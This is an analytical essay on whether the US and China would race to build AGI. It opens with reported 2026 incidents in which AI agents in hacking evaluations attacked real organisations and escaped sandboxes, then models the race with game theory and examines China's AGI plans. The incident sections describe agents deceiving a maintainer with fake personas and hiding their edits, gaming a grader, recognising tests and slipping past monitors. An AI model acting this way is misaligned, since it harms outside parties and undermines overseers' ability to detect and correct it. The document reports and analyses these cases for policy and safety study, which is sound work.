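After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described three cases in which the company's Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. In August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January. It then ran a broader search of 481 million records and found no others as serious.

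All four happened in exercises built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills. In each exercise, Claude had to find secret information on a fictional target's computer. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open.

Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company and found a real one with the same name. It recognised that the company was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise, and went on to download user data and delete records. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. An unreleased research model got into another company's systems but stopped when it concluded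 that they were real. In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

In July Anthropic considered the first three cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had told the models that everything they encountered was simulated. By September it had changed its mind. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in its run and added clearer signs that it was on the real internet. The model became more likely to admit that it might do real harm, but it kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence without the history of the task, were much more likely to recognise a real system.

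Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It found no attempt to conceal their actions, no cooperation between agents and no goal beyond the exercise. It also gave the research model less credit for stopping than it had at first, because the model kept attacking in most reruns.

Google's case involved the same fault at Irregular. Google confirmed in September that a Gemini model had entered protected systems at three companies in May, having mistakenly treated them as part of its test, according to Business Standard's *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026). Google said that the model had stopped each time. Until then, Google had been one of the few leading AI companies without a known lapse of this kind, as Sabin reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security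 testing mishap* (2026). In August, Meta had disclosed a similar incident linked to Irregular and said that it involved neither an escape from a secure environment nor a sophisticated attack.

Most of these cases came from one contractor's environments, so the evidence is less independent than the number of companies suggests. The open connection gave the models an opportunity, but no network setting made Opus 4.7 attack a company that it knew was real.

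### Deception in a British test

In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, and deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

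In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It posed as several invented people to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new name. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Another agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

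Anthropic found that its models hid no evidence in its own exercise, but that finding does not cover AISI's exercise, where one of the same models lied repeatedly to strangers. This is a reason not to generalise from four incidents.

AISI admits that its own choices contributed. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, and faulty instructions led some of them to think the exercise had no permitted solution. Some agents still misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly. AISI is also unsure when the agent understood it was dealing with real people.

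### Why good test results may not carry over

Developers test a model before release to predict how it will behave afterwards. Anthropic's tests did not detect misalignment this severe. Similarly, Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* that OpenAI paused its internal use of a model for long mathematical problems after the model behaved in ways that earlier tests had missed.

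One reason is that a model may recognise a test, as Rendall and colleagues noted. In the 2026 incidents, OpenAI's agents read the research paper behind ExploitGym to learn how the test would grade them. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about its attack, the model was more likely to admit possible harm if the researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer.

Suppose a company puts a model through 1,000 tests and it behaves well in every one. If the model acts the same way in tests as it does elsewhere, the company can be 95 per cent confident that it misbehaves less than about 0.3 per cent of the time. But if the model recognised 950 of the situations as tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 50 are evidence of how it behaves outside tests. The company can then be 95 per cent confident only that the model misbehaves less than about 6 per cent of the time.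 The company also has no reliable way to know which 50 they were.

Mythos 5 mistook the real internet for a test. Anthropic built a simulated copy of the exercise, in which Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time, but only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Progress is hard to measure because the newer models may be safer, or they may be better at recognising a simulation. Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world.

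### Who stopped the models?

People can't correct an AI if they don't know what it is doing, even when they could switch it off in seconds. The incidents differed a great deal in how long that took:

| Incident | When it happened | How people found out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 10–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, and a security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its own agents |
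| Claude models enter outside systems | From January | Anthropic searched its records in July and August |
| Gemini enters three companies' systems | May | Irregular alerted developers in late July |
| Agents target a software project | 25–28 July | AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July |
| An OpenAI model reaches the internet | 20 September | A reviewer acknowledged an alert within three minutes |

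People did not detect and stop the problem in every case. The attack on Hugging Face died down on 12 July mainly because many of the agents' runs had ended and the attack was not helping them fool the grader. Anthropic's runs had finished before anyone at the company knew what the models had done, and two of the victims had noticed nothing either. AISI did stop its agents within about an hour of the alert.

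OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). For example, one OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and the internet in late May, but the managers who dealt with a server failure in early July did not know how significant this was. They had the server rebuilt, which wiped the message board, and restarted the tests.

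On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training found a gap in an environment that should have had no internet access, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). It sent at least 20 questions to another company's chatbot, including one about the capital of France. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries*, the training run should have stopped automatically when the alert came, but staff had to halt it by hand, which took more than two hours. OpenAI had strengthened its security after July, but the improvements were not enough, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). The company paused some training of its most capable models and abandoned this model.

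Much of the record still supports the view that control is an engineering problem. Anthropic thinks its four incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been properly cut off from the internet. The filters on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three cases it studied closely. Developers and AISI had turned such filters off to measure the models' full abilities. In AISI's worst case, a single careful volunteer kept the malicious code out, though AISI acknowledges that the margin was narrow in several cases.

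As one of its fixes, Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. They would have missed such behaviour in Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led them to treat its environment as simulated and the harm as not real. Engineers in other fields rarely face this problem. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, did catch this kind of behaviour reliably.

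This is good evidence for the critics' claim that an advanced AI takes actions nobody ordered, sometimes after noticing that it should not. It is much weaker evidence for a lasting loss of control. People could shut the agents down once they intervened, and investigators found no sign of a hidden goal that would have persisted after the task. A government that wanted an AI for military hacking would still have reason to worry about Opus 4.7, which attacked the wrong company because the name matched.

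### What about Chinese models?

All the models named in these investigations are American. That is weak evidence that Chinese models behave better, because the cases came to light when American companies searched their own records and a British institute published its findings. According to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026), Hugging Face used a Chinese model on its own servers to respond to the attack. The model was useful for defence, but that does not show it would respect limits when given a difficult task of its own. In the experiment on forbidden shortcuts, the Chinese model GLM-5.1 took another team's credits, so the problem is not confined to American systems.

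The critics' claim about a Chinese AGI therefore depends mostly on inferring similar behaviour from similar training methods. Chinese companies also train agents by rewarding results, and some distil American models. OpenAI expects that many other developers' models, including freely downloadable ones, will soon be as capable as its July agents. If Chinese developers take no better precautions than OpenAI did, they may well have similar incidents, whether or not they publish them.

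### Amodei's forecast

Amodei concedes that the attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. He worries about what a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents would do. In September 2026, he forecast that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet through a lasting network of hijacked computers. He thought the damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

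Amodei gave no calculation for either figure, and the forecast is about what such agents could do, not how likely they are to do it. It also assumes that their abilities will improve faster than their alignment and everyone else's defences. The evidence on that is mixed. Anthropic's newer models did better than Mythos 5 in the simulated exercise, and software developers can use the same models to fix weaknesses before anyone exploits them. But OpenAI had another escape despite having two months and every incentive to prevent one.

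If Amodei is right about the scale, the damage would not fall mainly on the developer's foreign rivals. OpenAI's agents broke into the network of Hugging Face, which has its headquarters in New York, and then into OpenAI's own network.

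## If an unaligned AGI would harm its own country too, would governments still race?

Two governments can end up racing to build AGI even if they agree that it endangers them both. A government that expected an AGI to harm its own country would seem to have no reason to hurry, as Tegmark argues in *The Hopium Wars*. In an arms race the winner ends up better off than the loser, but Tegmark calls the race to AGI a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either one finishes. However, a Chinese AGI could also hurt only China's rivals.

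### Whom would a Chinese AGI harm?

A Chinese AGI could turn out in roughly four ways:

| What the AGI does | Effect on China | Effect on the United States | Do they share the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It obeys the Chinese state | The government gains power | It faces a much stronger rival | No |
| It misbehaves, but its developers contain it | Repairs and delay | Little, unless the AGI reached American systems | Barely |
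| It escapes and does most of its damage in China | Severe | Some, through shared networks and trade | Partly |
| It escapes and overpowers everyone | The government loses power | The government loses power | Fully |

Advocates of racing mainly fear an AGI that obeys Beijing. Tegmark's argument does little to address that fear, because it assumes that somebody will build AGI before anybody learns to control it. One reader of the essay replied that the real disagreement is about whether loss of control is a greater danger than near-permanent authoritarian rule. The reader put Amodei's estimate of an AI catastrophe at 5 to 25 per cent, and guessed that Amodei would put the chance of lasting authoritarianism at 50 to 75 per cent if nobody acted to prevent it. Whether or not the guess is right, someone with those beliefs could accept everything Tegmark writes about unaligned AGI and still want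 the United States to build AGI first.

Even an obedient AGI might eventually hurt the country that built it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five kinds of catastrophe in *Against racing to AGI*, and only a takeover by misaligned AGI requires the system to disobey. The other four are misuse by whoever controls the AGI, preventive war, a series of disruptions that together cause society to collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems because everyone who refuses to rely on them falls behind. China could suffer any of these after winning the race. But the harm might come years later, and a government could easily persuade itself that it would escape the harm.

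If the developers contained a misbehaving AGI, China would lose some time and money. Most of the incidents of 2026 were of this kind. In a 2025 RAND report, *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon note that minor accidents could provoke a public backlash and slow a country down. That might give a government reason to be careful, but hardly reason to abandon AGI.

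An escaped AGI that did most of its damage in China, perhaps by disabling payment systems or power stations, would be far more serious for Beijing. The Soviet Union bore much of the damage from the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, although the fallout reached much of Europe. A cynical American official might even welcome a Chinese AI accident on that scale. Rendall and colleagues write that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of superintelligence. They point out that during the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Their claim is convincing for a system that could spread across the world, but less so for one that mostly harmed China.

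If an AGI overpowered everyone, it would not matter who had built it. Rendall and colleagues describe international relations as an anarchy, meaning that no authority stands above states. A state with a decisive advantage could become that authority, but an escaped superintelligence might do so instead. Tegmark expects such a superintelligence to overthrow the US government along with every other human centre of power.

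The claim that an unaligned AGI would harm everyone therefore holds fully only for a takeover. No takeover has happened, and the AI systems that escaped in 2026 did limited damage. But advocates of racing cannot easily dismiss a takeover as unlikely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a state gains a decisive advantage only if it stays in control of its most powerful systems. An intelligence explosion would give the state its best chance of a large lead, but also the least time to check what it was building.

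*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state's attempt to dominate through AI threatens other states whether or not it keeps control of the AI. A Chinese AGI would therefore threaten the United States either way, and the risk of China losing control gives Washington a further reason to want it to stop. But that risk is no reason for Washington to build AGI faster, since an American AGI could escape control too.

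### A game between two governments

A simple game can show when a shared danger would stop a race. Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to race to AGI or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. A country gets +1 if it wins and −1 if its rival wins. If anyone loses control of an AGI, both countries get −*D*, where *D* measures how bad that would be. If both hold back, each gets 0.

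Let *s* be the chance of losing control if one country races alone, and *r* the chance if both race. When both race, each is equally likely to win. The average results for one country are then:

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0 | −(1 − *s*) − *sD* |
| **Race** | (1 − *s*) − *sD* | −*rD* |

The bottom right cell contains no term for winning or losing because the two are equally likely and cancel out.

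If its rival holds back, a country does better by racing when (1 − *s*) − *sD* > 0, or *s* < 1/(1 + *D*). If its rival races, the country does better by racing too when −*rD* > −(1 − *s*) − *sD*, which simplifies to (*r* − *s*)*D* < 1 − *s*. The left side of this last inequality is the expected harm that a second racer adds, and the right side is what a country gains by competing instead of letting its rival win.

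Suppose that losing control would be ten times as bad as losing the race, so *D* = 10. A country then gains by racing alone if it puts the risk below 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. The next table gives the results for three sets of beliefs about the risk:

| Risk if one races | Risk if both race | Race alone | Hold back while the rival races | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 0.45 | −1.45 | −1 | Race, whatever the rival does |
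| 20% | 25% | −1.2 | −2.8 | −2.5 | Do what the rival does |
| 20% | 40% | −1.2 | −2.8 | −4 | Hold back, whatever the rival does |

With risks of 5 and 10 per cent, both countries race. Each would rather race alone than have both hold back, because 0.45 is better than 0. Each would also rather race than let the other race unopposed, because −1 is better than −1.45. They end up with −1 each, when both could have had 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both would do better if they cooperated. Both governments know that the disaster would hit them equally and be ten times as bad as defeat, and they still accept a 10 per cent chance of it.

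Governments race partly because each counts only its own losses. A country that races alone gains 0.45 on average while its rival loses 1.45, for a combined loss of 1.

When the risk of disaster is 20 per cent with one racer and 25 per cent with two, neither country would race if it were sure the other would hold back. But a country that expects the other to race does better by racing too, because joining adds only 5 percentage points to the risk. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together. Either can catch a rabbit alone, so a hunter who doesn't trust the other to help will go after a rabbit instead. Katzke and Futerman think the race to superintelligence has this structure, which they call a trust dilemma.

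If a second racer raises the risk from 20 to 40 per cent, each country should hold back even if the other is racing. Tegmark's argument depends on a large increase like this. He expects the United States and China to restrict uncontrollable AGI out of self-interest, without waiting for a treaty, and quotes the film *WarGames*: "the only winning move is not to play". A reader objected that the only winning move is an agreement, which is right if a second racer adds only a little danger.

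The two conditions can also combine so that each country wants to race only if the other stays out. This happens, for example, when the risk is 5 per cent with one racer and 20 per cent with two. A country that races alone gets a payoff of 0.45, but if both race, each gets −2, which is worse than letting the rival race alone. This is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A government would gain by convincing its rival that it would never slow down. Public promises to win no matter what therefore make some sense, but if both governments make them, neither can easily back down.

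In all these examples, the harm is equally severe and equally shared. Only the risks change, and a government's choice depends on what it believes about them. A shared danger therefore doesn't end a race unless governments also believe the danger is large enough. If a rival is already racing, a government's response depends on how much danger it would add by joining.

### How likely would disaster have to be?

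*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, uses almost the same game. It responds to the writer Hunter Ash, who argued that nuclear deterrence has no equivalent for AGI because, in the view of people worried about AI, building an AGI is the same act as "firing" it. Ash concluded that a country would have to race unless it put the chance of doom "well north of 50%".

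That figure is right only if doom is about as bad as winning is good (*D* = 1). If doom is 9 times as bad, each country prefers joint restraint to racing alone once the risk passes 10 per cent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 per cent. The post notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have both given probabilities of 10 per cent or more, and argues that, by the industry's own estimates, an agreement with China should be possible.

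This inference is a little hasty, because an overall estimate of doom includes the risk from a crowded race between many companies, whereas *s* is the risk if one country races and the other holds back. A country racing alone could take more time over safety. Amodei could therefore consistently estimate the overall risk at 10 per cent and believe that an unopposed American project would be much safer. The post also acknowledges that each side would need to be sure the other was complying, which is the hard part of any agreement.

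The threshold for racing alone does not depend on how bad it would be to lose, because a country whose rival is holding back is not about to lose. Aschenbrenner's fear of Chinese domination can therefore justify racing if China is racing, but not if it has verifiably stopped.

### How much danger does a second racer add?

The LessWrong post assumes that two racers are no more dangerous than one, because the first superintelligence to appear would defeat or prevent any other. Under that assumption *r* equals *s*, and a country whose rival is racing always does best to race too. If it stays out, it faces the same chance of disaster and gives up its chance of winning.

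The result changes if either project could cause the disaster by itself. If two projects each have an independent 20 per cent chance of losing control, there is a 36 per cent chance that at least one will. With *D* = 10, each country's expected loss would be 3.6 if both raced, but a country that held back while its rival raced would expect to lose 2.8. More generally, when the two risks are equal and independent, joining the race is better than holding back only if *s* is less than 1/*D*. That is 10 per cent in this example, barely above the 9 per cent threshold for starting a race. The post's author made a similar point in reply to a reader, saying that restraint can become the only stable outcome if the loser's AI can also cause doom.

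Competition might also make each project more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suppose that racing doubles the speed of development. Researchers would then have half as long to study each generation of AI and use it for safety research before a more capable one replaced it. They borrow a simple picture from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which development is safe only while the most capable AI stays below the level that developers know how to handle. Testing can warn developers that they are about to exceed that level, but the warning doesn't help if competition prevents them from stopping.

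Advocates of racing reasonably reply that slowing AI down would also slow some safety research, because alignment researchers learn most from studying advanced models and increasingly use them as assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant this but answer that faster machines cannot do everything, since passing laws, negotiating with China and adapting public institutions all take time. A race also encourages secrecy, which makes public debate harder. These seem good reasons to expect *r* to be higher than *s*, but they don't show how much higher, and the choice between racing and holding back can depend on the size of the difference.

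The second racer could even reduce the danger if it were more careful than the first. Suppose a Chinese project would have a 20 per cent chance of losing control and an American one 10 per cent. If racing did not change those risks, each project was equally likely to win, and only the winner's system mattered, the overall risk would be 15 per cent. American participation would then make everyone safer, including the Chinese. This is the best argument for racing that takes the danger of unaligned AGI seriously, but it works only if American companies are more careful and stay that way under pressure. If the pressure raised both risks by 10 percentage points, the overall risk would be 25 per cent, higher than the 20 per cent risk from the Chinese project alone. The public record does not show that American companies are more careful, since all the major escapes disclosed in 2026 involved American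 models.

### What if the damage stayed at home?

The game assumes that losing control of an AGI would hurt both countries equally. The calculation would change if the AGI did most of its damage in the country that built it.

The best response to a racing rival changes if the risks stay at 20 per cent for one racer and 25 per cent for two, but only the country that loses control suffers the −10. A country that holds back while its rival races loses 1 if the rival succeeds, or 0.8 on average. If it races too, it has a 12.5 per cent chance of being the one whose AGI escapes, for an average loss of 1.25. It should therefore hold back, whereas its best response was to race when both countries shared the damage.

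Staying out of an AGI race protects a country from a disaster confined to its rival's borders, but much less from a global one, so a government might decide that it may as well compete. The shared danger gives each government a strong reason to prevent a race, but it can weaken the reason to stay out once the other side has started. Advocates and critics of racing can both cite this danger because advocates are usually thinking about a race already under way, and critics about one that could still be avoided.

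### What the published models assume

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes the best-known model of an AI race, in which several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus precautions wins, and the winner's level of precaution is the probability that its AI is safe. Teams also differ in enmity, meaning how much they mind a rival's success. A team with no enmity is as happy with a rival's safe AI as with its own, while a team with maximum enmity considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

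The danger rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. Suppose, for example, that differences in skill can be as large as the advantage a team would gain by dropping all precautions, and that nobody knows how skilled anyone is. Two teams with maximum enmity would each take half the possible precautions, giving a 50 per cent chance of disaster. With five such teams, the chance would be 80 per cent. If the two teams had half as much enmity, they would take full precautions and the risk would fall to zero.

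Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. When both teams in the example know exactly how skilled the other is, the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows, so a team with a narrow lead can take almost none. The average chance of disaster rises from 50 per cent to about 67 per cent. This suggests that it could be harmful for the United States and China to learn how close their race is unless they also agree to slow down.

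These numbers depend on the assumption that the most hostile teams consider a disaster no worse than a rival's success. Governments that thought extinction much worse than defeat would take more precautions. But teams in the model cannot stay out of the race, so it cannot show whether the danger would persuade anyone to do so.

Abraham and colleagues also assume that somebody will build AGI. Two countries each choose either to keep a normal pace or to accelerate and give less attention to risk. Whoever gets AGI first receives *A*, and the other receives a smaller benefit, *B*. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates wins with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the extra danger. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*.

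For example, if *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 20 per cent, accelerating against a slower rival brings an extra benefit of 2.4. If the shared cost is 1, both countries accelerate. If the shared cost is 5, two countries that trust each other keep to the normal pace and receive 6 each. But if one accelerates, the other does better by accelerating too, since it receives 1 instead of −1.4.

In this model, a country's best response to an accelerating rival is to accelerate too, however great the harm. This is because the model assumes the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among the model's limitations and say that strategies would change if a second accelerating country added to the risk. They also consider a game of chicken unrealistic under their assumptions, but one can arise if the second country adds enough danger.

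The RAND report has a second version in which the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Cooperation is easier if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, because governments then care more about what they earn in the meantime. In the same example, with a shared cost of 1 and a 10 per cent chance of AGI arriving in each round, a country will keep to the normal pace if doing so earns it about 0.16 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 per cent, it has to earn 1.4 more. One would normally expect the faster country to earn more, so something like sanctions or a ban on its products would have to reverse this.

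Each government could also keep to the normal pace as long as the other did, and threaten to accelerate permanently after any breach. This can work when AGI is far off and both countries gain more from careful progress than from racing. Both must be able to detect breaches, and the threat weakens as AGI approaches, because a country that breaks the agreement just before AGI arrives has little retaliation to fear. If this is right, an agreement would be easier to sustain early, when the danger still seems remote, than later, when more people believe in it.

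Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with a table of payoffs that reflects the advocates' view. Two countries that hold back get 3 each, two that race get 2 each, and a country that races alone gets 4 while its rival gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. They then lower the payoff for racing together to 1 because of the dangers, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. Finally, they raise the payoff for holding back together to 5 because cooperation makes both sides safer, and the game becomes a stag hunt.

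Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the numbers in their tables matters. That order comes from their judgements about the world, so the tables illustrate their argument but cannot prove it. Even in the final table, a country whose rival is certain to race gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. They decline to say what a country should do in that situation, partly because human extinction might be much worse than their numbers reflect. They reply instead that no rival is certain to race and that American racing would make Chinese racing more likely. This is a fair criticism of premise 2, that China will not stop, but it does not answer the advocates' hardest case, in which China would race regardless.

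*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion from Tegmark. In its model, a greater risk of catastrophe enlarges the "suicide region", the range of conditions in which rational competitors deploy AGI even though they expect a net loss. They do so because only the winner has even a small chance of controlling the AGI. The model assumes that the winner takes nearly everything and that a catastrophe would spare nobody, so staying out offers little protection. If the second country could still live tolerably after its rival won, it would have more to lose from a catastrophe and a better reason to hold back.

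More recent models try to include both possibilities. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) calculates how severe a disaster must be before a moratorium on superintelligence is in each state's own interest. Its outcomes include a "safe loss", in which a rival wins but the loser remains safe. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, finds that cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation. The models' results differ mainly because they use different assumptions about what happens to the loser and how much danger each racer adds, neither of which the models can establish.

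### Why leaders might gamble anyway

Governments act on their own estimates of risk, which may be too low. Suppose that racing alone carries a 20 per cent chance of losing control, but a president thinks the chance is 2 per cent. With *D* = 10, the president expects to gain 0.78 by racing, but the true expected result is a loss of 1.2. Rendall and colleagues think leaders may dismiss the danger because they have never experienced anything like it. They cite the precedent of nuclear weapons, where decades without a nuclear war have led governments to behave as if deterrence will always work. A long run of obedient AI systems might have the same effect.

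Danger from a rival is also easier to imagine. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) observes that the risk of strategic defeat is immediate, while the risk of misalignment is in the future. It describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma in which a country's security is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Any country that slows down alone becomes less secure by that measure. But the formula leaves out the harm from losing control of AGI, so it cannot show that racing would be rational for a government that considered that harm. It may accurately describe how governments behave when they think only about the balance of power.

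Some leaders might accept the risk knowingly. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that defeat by communism was worse than the risk of nuclear war. They fear that officials could similarly tolerate a 10 per cent or higher chance of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind a rival.

Extreme fear of defeat gives a government a reason to race only when its rival is racing. With risks of 20 and 40 per cent, holding back was always best, but suppose that a government considers defeat five times as bad as victory is good. Against a racing rival, its average result is now −6 if it holds back and −5.2 if it races, so it races. Against a rival that holds back, racing still gives −1.2 and holding back still gives 0. A government that fears defeat this much should therefore be eager for an agreement it can trust, and should race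 only if it cannot get one.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe how the Manhattan Project's scientists considered whether the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable probability at three in a million. Under the formula for racing alone, that threshold would mean treating the disaster as more than 300,000 times as bad as success was good, whereas accepting a 10 per cent risk would mean treating it as only nine times as bad. Compton did not derive his figure from this formula, but the gap shows how far a race could push officials from the standard set by the bomb's builders.

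Leaders might also race for personal reasons. A commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing could fear dying before a delayed cure arrives. A dictator who expects to be overthrown after losing the race might also care little whether a foreign army or a machine does it. The harm to a country differs from the harm to the people running it, but the models usually treat them as the same.

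Finally, a race can begin even if most governments are cautious. Suppose Beijing puts the risk at 20 per cent if one country races and 25 per cent if both do, while Washington puts it at 5 and 10 per cent. Washington races whatever Beijing does. Beijing would prefer that neither race, but once Washington does, Beijing does better by racing too. Swapping the two capitals gives the same result. If Beijing instead believed that a second racer would raise the risk to 40 per cent, it would stay out, but it would still face the risk from the American project.

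When any one of several actors can take a dangerous step, the one who most underestimates the danger decides for everyone, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. If five developers each had an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that their AGI was safe, there would be a 41 per cent chance of at least one making that mistake. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found 72 AGI research projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Very few of these projects could afford to train a leading model, and governments can restrain companies on their own territory. But a government that exempts its companies from safety rules because it fears China leaves the decision to the least cautious of them.

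Rendall and colleagues think that if one country found a reliable way to align AI and shared it, other countries would probably adopt it, since none of them wants its own system to escape. In the game, however, partial progress on alignment could start a race that fear had prevented, unless the two governments had some other reason to keep their agreement. Suppose they are holding back because racing alone carries a 20 per cent risk. If better safety methods cut the risk to 5 per cent for one racer and 10 per cent for two, racing would become worthwhile again, and each country's average result would fall from 0 to −1. If both countries were already racing, reducing the risk from 25 to 10 per cent would improve each one's average result from −2.5 to −1.

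## Is China racing to build AGI, and does it fear losing control?

Whether a country does better by racing often depends on what it expects its rival to do. Premise 2 of the China trap argument is that China will not stop. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 8 September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, quotes him in its report *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

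Many Americans go further and say that China is racing to AGI. China's published plans give little support to that claim. But China could reach AGI without racing if it continued its work while others stopped, so disproving the race would not disprove premise 2.

### What Beijing is aiming for

China's fullest national AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. Its purpose is to spread AI through industry, lift the economy and help the country cope with demographic problems. In the Five-Year Plan released in March 2026, the government does promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but it commits to no particular path. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Transformer that the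 Communist Party asks what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, has done most to challenge the race story. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, a 2025 essay for The Wire China, he and the researcher Kristy Loke argued that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt AGI is imminent and consider today's methods a promising step that will probably fall short of it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of a Manhattan-type project and concluded that the race to AGI is between American companies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* similarly describes the stronger forms of the race story as almost exclusively Western.

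Chinese companies do compete hard, but often for goals other than AGI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Transformer that they are racing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines, partly because they lack chips and partly because Beijing wants it. According to Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has more than 100 million daily users, and Alibaba's Qwen models have more than 700 million downloads.

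The best evidence against a state-led race is that, according to Transformer, China has made no concerted move to centralise its compute. A serious national AGI project would need to do so, and taking chips away from Alibaba and ByteDance would be harder to hide than a secret aim left out of a strategy document.

Much of this case comes from overlapping sources. Transformer based its article on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, and Rendall and colleagues cite his work in an article that finds that China is not yet "bent on racing to superintelligence". Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than that of three independent investigations, though anyone can check the plans they rely on.

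### Companies and programmes that do want AGI

Official plans are also a poor guide to what private companies will build. Graylin, who has spent 35 years building technology businesses for American companies in China, writes that neither government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before January 2025. If so, a Chinese company could get close to AGI while officials were still planning how to use AI in factories and hospitals.

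The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and Alibaba have all said that their companies are pursuing AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told a company conference that AGI was only a starting point and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. Transformer replies that these companies spend a fraction of what Western ones do, and compares the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu had raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone put into OpenAI. Choosing Zhipu favors Transformer's argument, because Alibaba had announced about $53 billion for cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. But American spending is still much larger, and Graylin puts it at more than $800 billion a year.

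The state also backs at least one AGI programme, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, led by Zhu Songchun. *Panda vs. Eagle* (Brakel, 2024) reports that *The Economist* named Zhu and the science minister, Yin Hejun, as leading opponents of restraint. Yet Zhu doubts that ever larger language models will lead to AGI and thinks AGI will need a body to act in the physical world. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, agrees that AGI will need a body but has warned that reckless AI development could threaten humanity. If Zhu and Yao are right about what AGI requires, frontier compute matters less than US policymakers think.

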